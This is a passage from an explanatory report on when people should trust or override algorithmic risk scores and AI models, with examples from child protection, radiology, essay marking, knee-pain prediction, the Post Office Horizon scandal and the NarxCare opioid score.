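Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a risk score in another child-protection system. As Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise it, giving workers access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection, especially among low-risk children. Hospital injuries are a better test of the score than foster-care placements, because child-protection staff do not decide who gets injured. The result on race is harder to apply to Allegheny County, because only 4% of the children in the trial were Black. The results suggested that the score had freed workers to concentrate on other important parts of an allegation, so the benefit may have come from combining the score with that information rather than deferring to it.

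In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), researchers who had no part in building the tool analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to say that the algorithm gave too much weight to the family's history or knew too little about its circumstances. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score had changed a decision.

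The caseworkers' discounting of the scores looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, although we can't tell from the transcripts alone whether they were wrong to do it. Even at the maximum score of 20, a child had only a 35% chance of leaving home within two years. Eiermann and colleagues found no objection in principle to using algorithms. They suggest that discounting inconvenient or uninformative scores limits how much a tool can change decisions, which may explain the modest effects found in other studies.

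*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) also reports modest effects, from a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams that met in the morning could see a score, but those that met in the afternoon could not. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive form of investigation more often. These effects faded after the first months. Vaithianathan, who helped build the Allegheny tool, is again an author.

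The evidence for those effects is weak. Morning teams sent 48% of children's cases for investigation and afternoon teams sent 37%, although the average risk scores were about the same. The researchers lack reliable records of which reports went to morning and afternoon teams before the tool arrived, so they cannot rule out that the teams already differed. Their working paper also states in one place that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk reports and in another that it increased them.

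## What models miss when their data are incomplete, and who notices

The hotline's software read missing histories as zeros and still produced normal-looking scores. Most models likewise return a number for every case, and the number looks the same whether or not the data contained what mattered. The person handling a case can easily notice some gaps but cannot see others. A few are gaps in human judgement that a model has helped to expose.

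### How a gap in the data becomes a score

When a relevant fact was never recorded, or the developers left it out, a model gives the average answer for cases that look alike without it. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to explain why radiologists want a patient's clinical history, which the AI system in their experiment never received. Giving radiologists the history reduced the average distance between their estimates and a specialist panel's verdict by 4.0%.

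A group or type of case can also be present in the data but rare. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and the model can usually keep that total low while doing badly on a group that supplies 2% of the cases. Emma Pierson and colleagues measured the effect in 2021 with models that estimated knee pain from X-rays. Black patients in their data reported more pain than other patients, and the researchers calculated how much of this difference various measures of knee damage could explain. Models trained on a mixed group of patients explained 4.9 times as much of it as radiologists' standard grades did. A model trained on the same number of X-rays, but none from Black patients, explained only 2.3 times as much as the grades.

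A model trained on a proxy outcome can have complete data and make accurate predictions, but of the wrong thing. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a well-known case, a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores than their illnesses warranted. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

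A model can learn past judgements from its labels, the answers attached to its training examples. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how this happens when specialists label bone marrow cells. If one specialist labels all the images, the model learns that person's version of the standard. If several specialists vote, keeping only the majority's answer removes any record that the cell was borderline. Developers usually test the model on labels of the same kind, so the specialists' mistakes count as correct answers when the model repeats them.

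For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months watching managers at a large American hospital evaluate five AI tools for radiology. The developers had reported high accuracy. One tool, which estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, had scored 0.989 out of 1 on a standard measure. Yet all five did poorly in the hospital's own trials. When the managers looked for the reason, they began to question the "ground truth", the labels that developers treat as correct. For three of the tools, these labels were specialists' opinions on questions that good specialists often disagree about.

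The trials do not prove that the tools were wrong, because the standard the hospital tested them against was also largely its radiologists' opinions. The developers of a mammogram tool had checked it against biopsies, which are better evidence of cancer than the single radiologist's reading the hospital mostly relied on. A manager who reviewed the results said that both the model and the radiologist had often been wrong.

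The managers also learned that the radiologists whose readings the developers used for the mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier scans, because the developers wanted people and the model to have the same input. But comparing scans over time is a basic part of a radiologist's job, so this apparently fair arrangement removed one of their main advantages.

Finally, the world can change after training, so that a pattern the model learned no longer holds. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from internet searches, is a well-known example. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected changes to Google's search service were partly responsible. If the search page starts suggesting flu-related terms, more people will search for them even if no more people are ill.

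### Why average accuracy hides a gap

Developers usually report accuracy as an average over all the test cases, which can be high even when the model fails on the cases that matter most. Gitau's example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by checking whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in a patient's bone marrow. Suppose a sample of 1,000 cells contains 120 plasma cells, or 12%. A model misses 40 of them and labels every other cell correctly. It is 96% accurate, but it counts only 80 plasma cells, or 8%, which is below the threshold, so the doctor may miss the cancer.

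Reporting accuracy separately for plasma cells would expose this problem, since the model found only two-thirds of them. But that figure is still an average, and Gitau points out that a model might recognise typical plasma cells well and fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease. Someone has to suspect that a subgroup matters before they can test it, and the test data have to contain enough examples of it.

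Testing each group separately doesn't reveal every kind of gap, however. An evaluator who compared the spending algorithm's predictions with actual spending, for Black and white patients separately, could find it accurate for both groups and still miss the gap, because the test would use the same proxy as the algorithm.

Gitau recommends that models report their confidence and leave doubtful cases unclassified. Many systems display only the most likely label, so a cell with a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being another type appears simply as a plasma cell. Reporting the probabilities would show users how uncertain that label is. Stated confidence is less useful when the model lacks a relevant fact. The model that gave all 100 students a 30% risk of failing was well calibrated, but it had no data on night jobs, so a rule for leaving doubtful cases unscored would not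 have singled out the students who had them.

### Essays that models undervalue

In essay marking, the person and the model usually read the same text, so a disagreement is less likely to come from a missing fact. The Cambridge-led project described earlier still found large differences. According to OpRaise, the combined marks from three AI models matched the human degree class for 63% of essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The University of Cambridge summarised this as "around half the time", which is correct as an average of the three universities' rates. But Manchester Metropolitan supplied 456 of the 761 essays, so the rate across all the essays was about 44%.

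Measuring agreement by degree class makes small differences in marks look large. Most degree classes in Britain are ten marks wide, and the models' marks differed from the human marks by an average of 5.2 points at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. If essays were spread evenly across the classes, a marker who was always exactly five points too high or too low would put half of them in the wrong class. A second human marker might also do badly on this measure. The correlation between the models' marks and the human marks was close to what the researchers would expect between two people at Cambridge, but lower at the other two universities.

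The pattern of the errors is better evidence against the models than the match rate. All three bunched their marks towards the middle, which lowered the marks of the best essays. On a scale where 1 means a model's marks are as spread out as the human marks, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.82. The researchers tried 27 sets of instructions with each model. Some included the full marking criteria, the expected spread of marks and a direct instruction to avoid bunching. Even the best instructions did not eliminate the bunching, so a lack of information about the marking scheme cannot fully explain it.

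Using one model to check another would not have revealed the problem either. At least two of the three models agreed on the degree class for more than 99% of the essays, and all three agreed on 56%. Their marks were closer to one another's than to the human marks. A university that treated agreement between models as confirmation would have been most reassured when all three made the same error. Alur and colleagues argue that a human opinion is especially valuable when similar models are likely to make similar mistakes.

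Noise in the human marks could explain some of this bunching. *Can AI Grade Like a Human?* (Zacharis and Papadakis, 2025) provides a useful check because its human markers were unusually consistent. Two people and an AI system used the same criteria to mark 91 essays by trainee teachers at two Greek universities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement was 0.884, while the AI system's was 0.406 with one of them and 0.279 with the other. The AI system also marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Noise in the human marks can explain little of that pattern, because the two people agreed so closely.

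People are therefore better able than these models to recognise an exceptional essay, at least on the courses tested. But on the British exams for 16-year-olds, models agreed with an examiner more closely than two examiners agreed with each other. The best explanation for this difference may be that university essays succeed in more varied ways, but differences in the models and instructions could also matter.

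A lecturer may also know things that are not in the essay. A member of staff at Manchester Metropolitan told the researchers that an AI marker ignores conversations in which a student has shared ideas. Knowing about those conversations could help a lecturer write useful feedback, but using them to set the mark could favour students who talk to their lecturers more. Universities that mark work anonymously exclude such information on purpose.

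### Radiologists with and without a patient's history

Radiology makes it easier to separate what a person knows from how well they read an image. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes without the patient's clinical history and sometimes with it, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. They compared the radiologists with an AI system that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

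The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on the researchers' measure of accuracy, which is the chance that a reader rates a random patient with a condition as likelier to have it than a random patient without it. An ideal combination of its predictions with those of radiologists who had the history scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. Most radiologists would therefore have done better by copying the system, even though they had information that could have improved its predictions.

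The measured benefit of the history depends on the standard the researchers used. Many chest conditions have no definitive test. Five chest specialists had judged each case from the X-ray and the history, and their average opinion counted as correct. If the specialists gave the history too much weight, radiologists who did the same would have looked more accurate than they were. The results held under several other definitions of the correct answer, but all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

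Showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, because the benefits and harms cancelled out. The predictions helped when radiologists were unsure, or when the system gave a condition a very low probability. They did harm when radiologists were already confident that nothing was wrong, or when the system's predicted probability was in the middle range. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually assign a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly.

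Reliance on such a system can change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

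The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its flags as carefully. The rejection rates don't show which. Patients' death rate did not change, which is reassuring, but it could have stayed the same even if radiologists accepted more false alarms. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. If their patients were similar, at least one of these groups trusted the AI too much or too little.

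### When a human limit on an algorithm helps

An organisation does not have to choose between a person's decision and an algorithm's. It can let the algorithm decide within limits that a person sets. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse mathematically when this improves decisions. In their example, pricing software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol. The station manager knows that a rival around the corner charges $4.80 and refuses to go above $5.00. If the algorithm recommends A and the person sets a cap of H, then

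final decision = the smaller of A and H

A cap that is never below the best price can only help, because it blocks only prices that are too high. A cap that is too low will also block good recommendations. The manager does not know the best price, so the value of the cap depends on how far below that price the cap is when the manager sets it too low.

Suppose that the algorithm estimates an unknown quantity by averaging n past observations, which have a standard deviation of σ. Its mean squared error is σ²/n. Chen and colleagues show that a cap set independently of the data is sure to help if its mean squared error, in the cases where it is too low, is no more than

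σ² / 2n

With σ = 10 and 100 observations, such a cap can typically be too low by about 0.7 and still be sure to help, but with 10,000 observations it can be too low by only about 0.07. A person's rule of thumb is unlikely to become ten times as accurate in that time. A fixed cap that is sometimes too low may therefore help when data are scarce, but it will eventually do harm as data accumulate.

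This result depends on the algorithm's error shrinking towards zero, which may not happen if the algorithm lacks an important fact. Take an invented petrol station that sells

100 − 10 × (its own price) + 4 × (its rival's price)

gallons an hour. The two stations have always charged the same price, but the software has no data on the rival. In its records, each $1 increase in price reduced sales by only six gallons, because the rival had raised its price too. The software therefore underestimates how many customers would leave if this station alone raised its price. It recommends $8.33, the price that would bring in the most money if the rival always matched it.

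If the rival is charging $6.25, the station will take about $347 an hour at the recommended price and $391 if it matches the rival. Years of extra records would only narrow the software's estimate around $8.33, but the manager can correct the error by checking the rival's price across the road. If the rival charged less than $2.78, though, the station would do better to keep the software's price than to match.

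Chen and colleagues identify two other situations in which a human limit can help even when data are plentiful. In the first, the algorithm assumes the wrong kind of relationship, such as a straight line where the real one curves. In the second, some of the data are wrong, as with the hotline's zeros, and a simple rule can help because a few bad records barely affect it.

These are theoretical results about simple algorithms, but a field experiment cited by Chen and colleagues fits them well. Kesavan and Kushwaha let merchants change the recommendations of an automated stock-planning system. The changes reduced profits overall but increased them for growing products with little sales history. A company that looked only at the overall result would have stopped all the changes, including the profitable ones.

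### What standard grading missed in knee X-rays

People can also rely on an incomplete standard. Doctors commonly grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago by studying white British patients. Many people with low grades report severe pain. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade, and earlier research suggested that the extra pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress. That reasoning resembles the admissions manager's because it treats the grade as the baseline and attributes any departure from it to something about the patient.

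Pierson and colleagues tested this explanation with data on 4,172 patients. They trained a model to predict the pain patients reported in each knee, using only the X-ray, and tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays they had not used in training. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Among patients with the same standard grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of the overall gap. Among patients with the same score from the model, the difference was 6.1 points, so the model's score explained 43% of the gap.

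According to National Academies slides on the study, if a knee X-ray can predict pain, the pain is in the knee. That is persuasive as long as the model was not detecting a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers checked for this and found that the model also predicted pain better than the standard grade within racial groups. However, nobody knows which features of the X-rays the model used, and it still left more than half of the racial difference in pain unexplained. It accounted for only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

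The findings could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. Using the model's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. This was a simulation, and the researchers did not test whether the additional patients would benefit.

The model's advantage came partly from its labels. Hospitals have many X-rays with a radiologist's reading attached, as the National Academies' slides point out, but X-rays with a record of the patient's own pain are much harder to find. A model trained on radiologists' grades would have learned to ignore whatever the grading scale leaves out. Pierson and colleagues' model could find what the scale leaves out because it learned from patients' reports of their pain. A radiologist who gave one of these knees a low grade would have disagreed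 with the model because of a flaw in the scale, not because of carelessness or prejudice.

Models can also be better than doctors at working out which facts they need for a diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into an exercise. A doctor or an AI system started with a short summary and had to ask for each further finding or test result. The AI system, built around OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without reference material, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice. Even so, the result counts against the idea that only people notice when information is missing. Another program answered the system's questions in the exercise, but in a clinic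 somebody would have to examine the patient to answer them.

### What a stronger model can and cannot supply

A more capable model makes better use of the information it receives. Whether that closes a gap depends on the kind of gap.

| Gap | Would a stronger model close it? | What else would help | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact missing from the input | Only if other data hint at it, or the model can ask | Recording the fact or telling the model | Someone who has met the person or knows the local situation |
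| A rare group or type of case | Partly, if the model learns well from few examples | More examples, and separate tests | A specialist in such cases, or an analyst comparing groups |
| A proxy outcome | No, it would predict the proxy more accurately | A better outcome to predict | Someone who asks what the score measures |
| Labels that copy past judgements | Not if it learns to match the same labels | Evidence from outside the profession's own opinions, such as biopsies or patients' reports | People whose experience contradicts the labels |
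| A world that has changed | Only if it receives current information | Recent data and regular checks | Staff who see the change, or an analyst tracking errors |

Stronger models may well overcome the essay models' weaknesses. An essay's text contains nearly everything a marker needs, and a model that followed the argument better would have less reason to reward length and vocabulary. The Cambridge-led project tested models current in April 2026, and its report accepts that the technology could soon be good enough. A university would have to test each new model on its own essays to find out, because results differed so much between the three universities.

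Greater capability could make a proxy problem harder to notice. A stronger version of the spending algorithm would predict costs more accurately, so managers might trust it more. But it would still give lower scores to patients the health system had spent too little on.

A model can also be given information that only people had before. The AI system that Agarwal and colleagues used had no access to clinical histories, mainly because privacy rules make it difficult to assemble them for training. If a hospital solved this problem, it could give a model the same notes and test results that its radiologists see. The only information the radiologists would have that the model lacked would be what nobody had written down, such as something a doctor mentioned on the telephone.

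For the manager with scores of 10 and 7, this means the reader could be right for two reasons. The reader may know a relevant fact that wasn't in the model's data. In that case, the manager can ask for the fact, confirm it and decide whether it should count. Or the reader may have seen merit in the essay that the model missed. The manager can check that by asking other experienced readers to mark the essay without seeing either score, and a later model might give a score similar to theirs.

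## Cases in which people were disbelieved because the computer was trusted

A manager will look into a reader's reasons only if the manager thinks the model might be wrong. Some organisations have instead treated a computer's output as settled and held it against people who contradicted it. The largest documented case concerns people who ran post offices in Britain. Another concerns an American patient whose prescription records made her look like a drug misuser.

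### The Post Office's accounting software

Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract with the Post Office, which the British government owns. Around September 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. If a branch had less money than Horizon's records implied, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss and held the sub-postmaster liable for it.

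Many of these losses had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), which the former judge Sir Wyn Williams chairs, found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses or gains that were "illusory rather than real". Some Fujitsu employees had discovered this before the system reached the branches. Sub-postmasters began complaining about false data almost at once, and Members of Parliament later took up their cause. But the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", in the inquiry's words. Its reasoning resembled the admissions manager's:

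1. Horizon's figures are correct.
2. The branch holds less money than Horizon shows.
3. So somebody at the branch stole the money or falsified the accounts.

The Post Office used this argument to prosecute sub-postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, and public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Another 50 to 60 people, and possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office also suspended thousands of sub-postmasters, many of whom were never charged with a crime.

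By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress. Some had paid back only tens or hundreds of pounds, while others had gone to prison or become bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to false shortfalls. The inquiry considers this a real possibility but could not establish the cause of each death.

Some shortfalls were real, and the inquiry accepts that some came from mistakes by sub-postmasters or their staff. But a system can be right about nearly every branch and still be wrong in most of the cases that lead to an accusation. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves take a large sum from 10 of 10,000 branches in a year, and that bugs create a large false loss at another 20. A manager could honestly call the software reliable because it produced no false loss at 99.8% of branches, even though 20 of the 30 large shortfalls were false. An investigator needs to know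 how often a reported shortfall is real, which can't be worked out from the software's overall reliability alone.

The Post Office was in a better position than any single sub-postmaster to find out whether the computer was wrong. It could compare complaints from across the country and look into unexplained surpluses, which an honest mistake might cause but theft would not.

Prosecutions and suspensions could have exposed the errors, but their outcomes often seemed to confirm the computer's data. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. Suspended sub-postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. A guilty plea or a repayment looks like an admission that money was missing, but some people pleaded guilty or repaid because they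 faced worse consequences if they disputed the computer's figures.

Automation bias explains only part of what happened, because anyone who knew about a fault in Horizon and denied it was not deferring to the computer. Investigators and jurors may have trusted the figures, but the inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong.

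About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments in two judgments, one on the sub-postmasters' contracts and one on Horizon's reliability. More recently, Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) that an influential group had told the Post Office there is a clear case that convictions based on Capture, another of its systems, are unsafe.

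Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. It did not learn from data or make predictions, and the false losses it reported came from faults that engineers could in principle trace. Whether money had gone missing was also a question of fact, whereas an essay has no single correct mark. However, a sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall could not inspect Horizon, and the organisations that could inspect it had reasons to defend it. A job applicant or patient who disputes an AI model's score may face the same problem.

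AI adds another difficulty, because a predictive model can be wrong about a person even when it works exactly as its developers intended. The model with no data on night jobs was wrong about 20 students, yet an engineer who searched it for bugs would find none.

### The presumption that a computer was working

English criminal law makes it harder to challenge computer evidence. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes a common law (judge-made) presumption "that computers producing evidence were operating correctly at the material time". A party can rebut this presumption with evidence.

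Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) links the end of this rule to an Act of 1999, the year Horizon's installation began. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both the old rule and the presumption that replaced it outdated in its *Submission in response to Call for Evidence on the Use of Evidence* (2025).

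The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that, under the presumption, a defendant first has to show that the software may not have been working correctly. Whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that it was. The defendant need not prove that a fault occurred, but even raising doubt was difficult for a sub-postmaster, who might know only that the cash did not match the screen. Saying so could look like an excuse. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that would have helped, such as records of known bugs. Defendants who pleaded guilty never tested the software in court.

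Some presumption that computers work correctly is practical, because courts rely on computer records constantly and proving that every phone or till was working would waste time when nobody disputes it. That argument is much weaker once a defendant says a particular figure is wrong. The party with the error logs can then investigate far more easily than the defendant can, so it makes sense to require that party to disclose the logs.

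The government has considered changing the presumption, but it seems to remain in force in late 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited evidence on the presumption from 21 January to 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the government's page still described the exercise only as closed, and there is no sign of a published response.

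According to the EWI, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. That line could be hard to draw. In Horizon, a branch's accounts looked like a record of its transactions, but bugs had created some of the losses in them. A reform that exempted anything that looked like a record might miss the kind of error that prompted the reform.

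### A patient with a high risk score

American doctors and pharmacists use a program called NarxCare to check a patient's history of opioids and other controlled drugs. It searches state prescription registries for signs that someone is collecting drugs from several doctors, then summarises the patient's risk in a few three-digit scores. Its maker, Bamboo Health, was formerly called Appriss.

WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan who asked to be identified only by her middle name. She had endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. In July 2020 a hospital admitted her in severe pain and said it would give her opioids through a drip. On the fourth day, a staff member told her she would get no more opioids, mentioned "how high some scores are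 in your chart", and said she obviously needed help unrelated to pain. The hospital sent her home still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

Kathryn later found a possible explanation in her two dogs' prescriptions for opioids and sedatives. The registries list an animal's drugs under its owner's name, so NarxCare may have counted her as a patient with many prescribers and some very high doses. This is her own explanation, and Appriss says such effects are "very rare". The score may also have been partly right, because she took a sedative for post-traumatic stress disorder, and combining that type of drug with opioids raises the risk of an overdose.

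If Kathryn's explanation is correct, she knew something her doctors did not, and they could have checked it by asking whom the prescriptions were for. By her account, the hospital discharged her before she understood what the problem was. Even an accurate overdose score would have been a reason to treat her pain carefully, but it would not have shown that the pain was unreal.

KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that Elizabeth Amirault was at an Indiana hospital in August 2022, waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. Amirault recalled a nurse practitioner saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics".

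Appriss says a score should not replace a doctor's judgement. But according to WIRED, most states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the registry before they supply controlled drugs, and they can lose their licences if they don't. Prosecutors can also pursue doctors who prescribe more than their peers or prescribe to patients with high scores. Doctors who refuse opioids to someone in real pain face no comparable scrutiny, so even doctors who doubt a score have a reason to act on it.

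### Whether this is testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for what happens when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. A standard example is a doctor who takes a woman's pain less seriously because he assumes that women exaggerate. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that scores like NarxCare's can cause the same wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

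1. Doctors often have little evidence of pain except what the patient tells them.
2. They therefore look for "markers of trustworthiness", signs that a patient is worth believing.
3. Some doctors now treat the risk score as such a marker, and a high score makes them doubt the patient.
4. The score is a poor marker, because it applies patterns from a population to an individual and nobody outside the company can examine how.
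5. So patients lose credibility for a bad reason, and those from disadvantaged groups lose it more often.

Pozzi accepts that a doctor may discount a patient's account for a good reason. The dispute is over whether the score is a good reason.

The evidence for the third step is suggestive. Pozzi cites interviews in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. The interviews show that the registries influence treatment, but a clinician who becomes suspicious after reading a list of prescriptions may not be deferring to an algorithm's score.

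The last step depends partly on what goes into the score, which is disputed. In *Dosing Discrimination*, Oliva (2022) lists criminal history, sexual trauma, method of payment and distance travelled for treatment among NarxCare's indicators, and argues that they are likely to count against marginalised patients. Appriss contradicted its marketing by telling WIRED that the scores use only the state prescription registries. Even if so, counting prescribers would disadvantage some very ill patients. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to look like "doctor shoppers" had cancer, which often requires several specialists.

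In one of two published replies challenging Pozzi's account, Gillett, writing about psychiatry, objects that it risks idealising medicine without algorithms, where doctors already disbelieve patients unfairly. Pozzi answers that a faulty score spreads the same error much more widely and leaves patients with fewer ways to contest it. A patient can sometimes escape one prejudiced doctor by seeing another, but the next doctor will see the same score. This difference is real, but a widely used score that was less biased than the average doctor could spread a benefit just as widely.

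Nguyen objects that Pozzi neglects automation bias, which Nguyen sees as the core of the problem. Pozzi agrees that it matters but argues that training doctors to be more critical would not be enough, because the law requires them to "observe" the program's recommendations. That seems to overstate the rule, since Pozzi's original article and WIRED both describe a duty to consult the records, which leaves a doctor free to disagree with them. Pozzi's broader point still holds, because a doctor who recognizes a bad score may still fear prosecution for ignoring it.

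Hummel (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Privilege Under Review*, arguing that a charge of testimonial injustice needs, among other things, evidence that prejudice caused the disbelief. A doctor who discounts a patient's word out of automation bias may be making a serious mistake, but it need not involve any view about who the patient is. The same could be true of an investigator who disbelieved a sub-postmaster only because the software showed otherwise.

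The other requirement is evidence of how accurate the score is compared with the judgement it displaces. If a validated score predicts addiction much better than patients or doctors do, giving their predictions less weight may be reasonable. Hummel therefore thinks critics should compare the score with that judgement before calling the practice unjust, and warns that rejecting useful tools because they are presumed unjust could also harm patients.

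Hummel nevertheless accepts that NarxCare is a case of injustice, because the evidence for its accuracy is poor. In a validation study by Cochran and colleagues, the patients whom a component of NarxCare flagged too readily were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This is good evidence that the errors affect people who need treatment. But Hummel does not show that prejudice made anyone disbelieve them, which was the first requirement. Hummel's verdict makes more sense on a structural account, such as Elizabeth Anderson's, in which institutions can exclude people's testimony without any individual deciding to.

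The demand for relative accuracy is fair for forecasts, but Kathryn's information about her dogs concerned whether the program had the right data. A score could predict addiction better than every doctor in Michigan and still be wrong about someone whose record included a dog's prescriptions.

A high score is weaker evidence than it looks when the outcome is rare. WIRED cites a study in which one in 314 privately insured patients in the highest-risk age group who had an opioid prescription developed a problem. If a hypothetical score flagged 90% of the patients who develop a problem and only 5% of the others, about one flagged patient in 18 would develop one. A patient's denial does not settle the matter either, because people who misuse opioids may deny it, so a high score gives a doctor a reason to ask more questions.

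The US Food and Drug Administration has not determined whether NarxCare's overdose score is accurate. In 2023 a policy group petitioned the agency to take the score off the market, and the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

Hummel also sees a danger in demanding evidence. Some illnesses, such as fibromyalgia, cause pain that established tests do not detect. If a hospital counts only test results as evidence, these patients cannot show that it has wrongly disbelieved them. A study of a score's accuracy would also miss such mistakes if it took doctors' suspicions as the correct answer.

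### How common such cases are

Case reports cannot show how often organisations wrongly believe a computer over a person. Journalists and inquiries look for complaints that seem justified, and a patient whom NarxCare correctly identified as misusing opioids has little reason to contact a journalist. A collection of case reports would therefore contain mostly computer errors even if the computer were nearly always right.

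Horizon had unusually many victims, but the inquiry could not establish exactly how many. The number of convictions does not show what share of all shortfalls was false. The accounts of Kathryn and Amirault show that staff have cited NarxCare scores when refusing opioids, but not how many patients this happens to or how many of the refusals were mistaken.

To find out, researchers would have to choose a sample of disagreements before anyone knew who was right, then investigate each one the same way. For a risk score, they could select flagged patients at random, check their prescriptions for errors, and compare the score's forecast with a doctor's independent forecast. They should include cases where the person gave in, because those cases produce no complaint.

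### Rules that make disagreement costly

Organisations can make it harder to disagree with a model without anyone deciding to distrust the people who do. The Allegheny hotline asked supervisors to give a reason for closing a flagged report, but not for investigating one. That can be sensible if missing a child in danger is a worse mistake than needlessly investigating a family. But a tired supervisor can save work by agreeing with the flag, and the county's records will then make the flag look more persuasive than it was.

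Written reasons are useful because they preserve information the system lacked. If someone notes that the prescriptions are for the patient's dogs, someone else can check the claim and correct the record. The burden falls less heavily on people who disagree with the system if the organisation also asks for reasons in a random sample of cases where people agreed. This would also expose people who agree without looking, and give people less reason to follow a recommendation just to protect themselves from blame, an incentive judges seem to feel.

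Approval rules can catch careless overrides, but an approver who reads only the file may miss the same facts that the system missed. Approval works better if the approver speaks to the patient, or at least has to respond to the specific fact that the first doctor raised.

The crudest rule is to judge staff by how often they override a system. It would not distinguish Ana from Ben, the invented advisers who each overrode the model for 20 of 100 students. Suppose their university limits each to ten overrides, and both pick at random from the students they would have flagged.

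| Overrides allowed | Ana's errors | Ben's errors (on average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 24 | 34 | 58 |
| 20 | 18 | 38 | 56 |

The limit adds two errors when there is one adviser of each kind, but would remove two if there were two Bens for every Ana. So a limit may be reasonable where most people's overrides are known to do harm, as in the mid-Atlantic bail court, but it will also stop some of the best overrides. An organisation that can learn the outcomes would do better to judge people on whether their overrides proved right. An unusually high or low override rate is still worth checking, as long as nobody treats it as proof of bias or carelessness.

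### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

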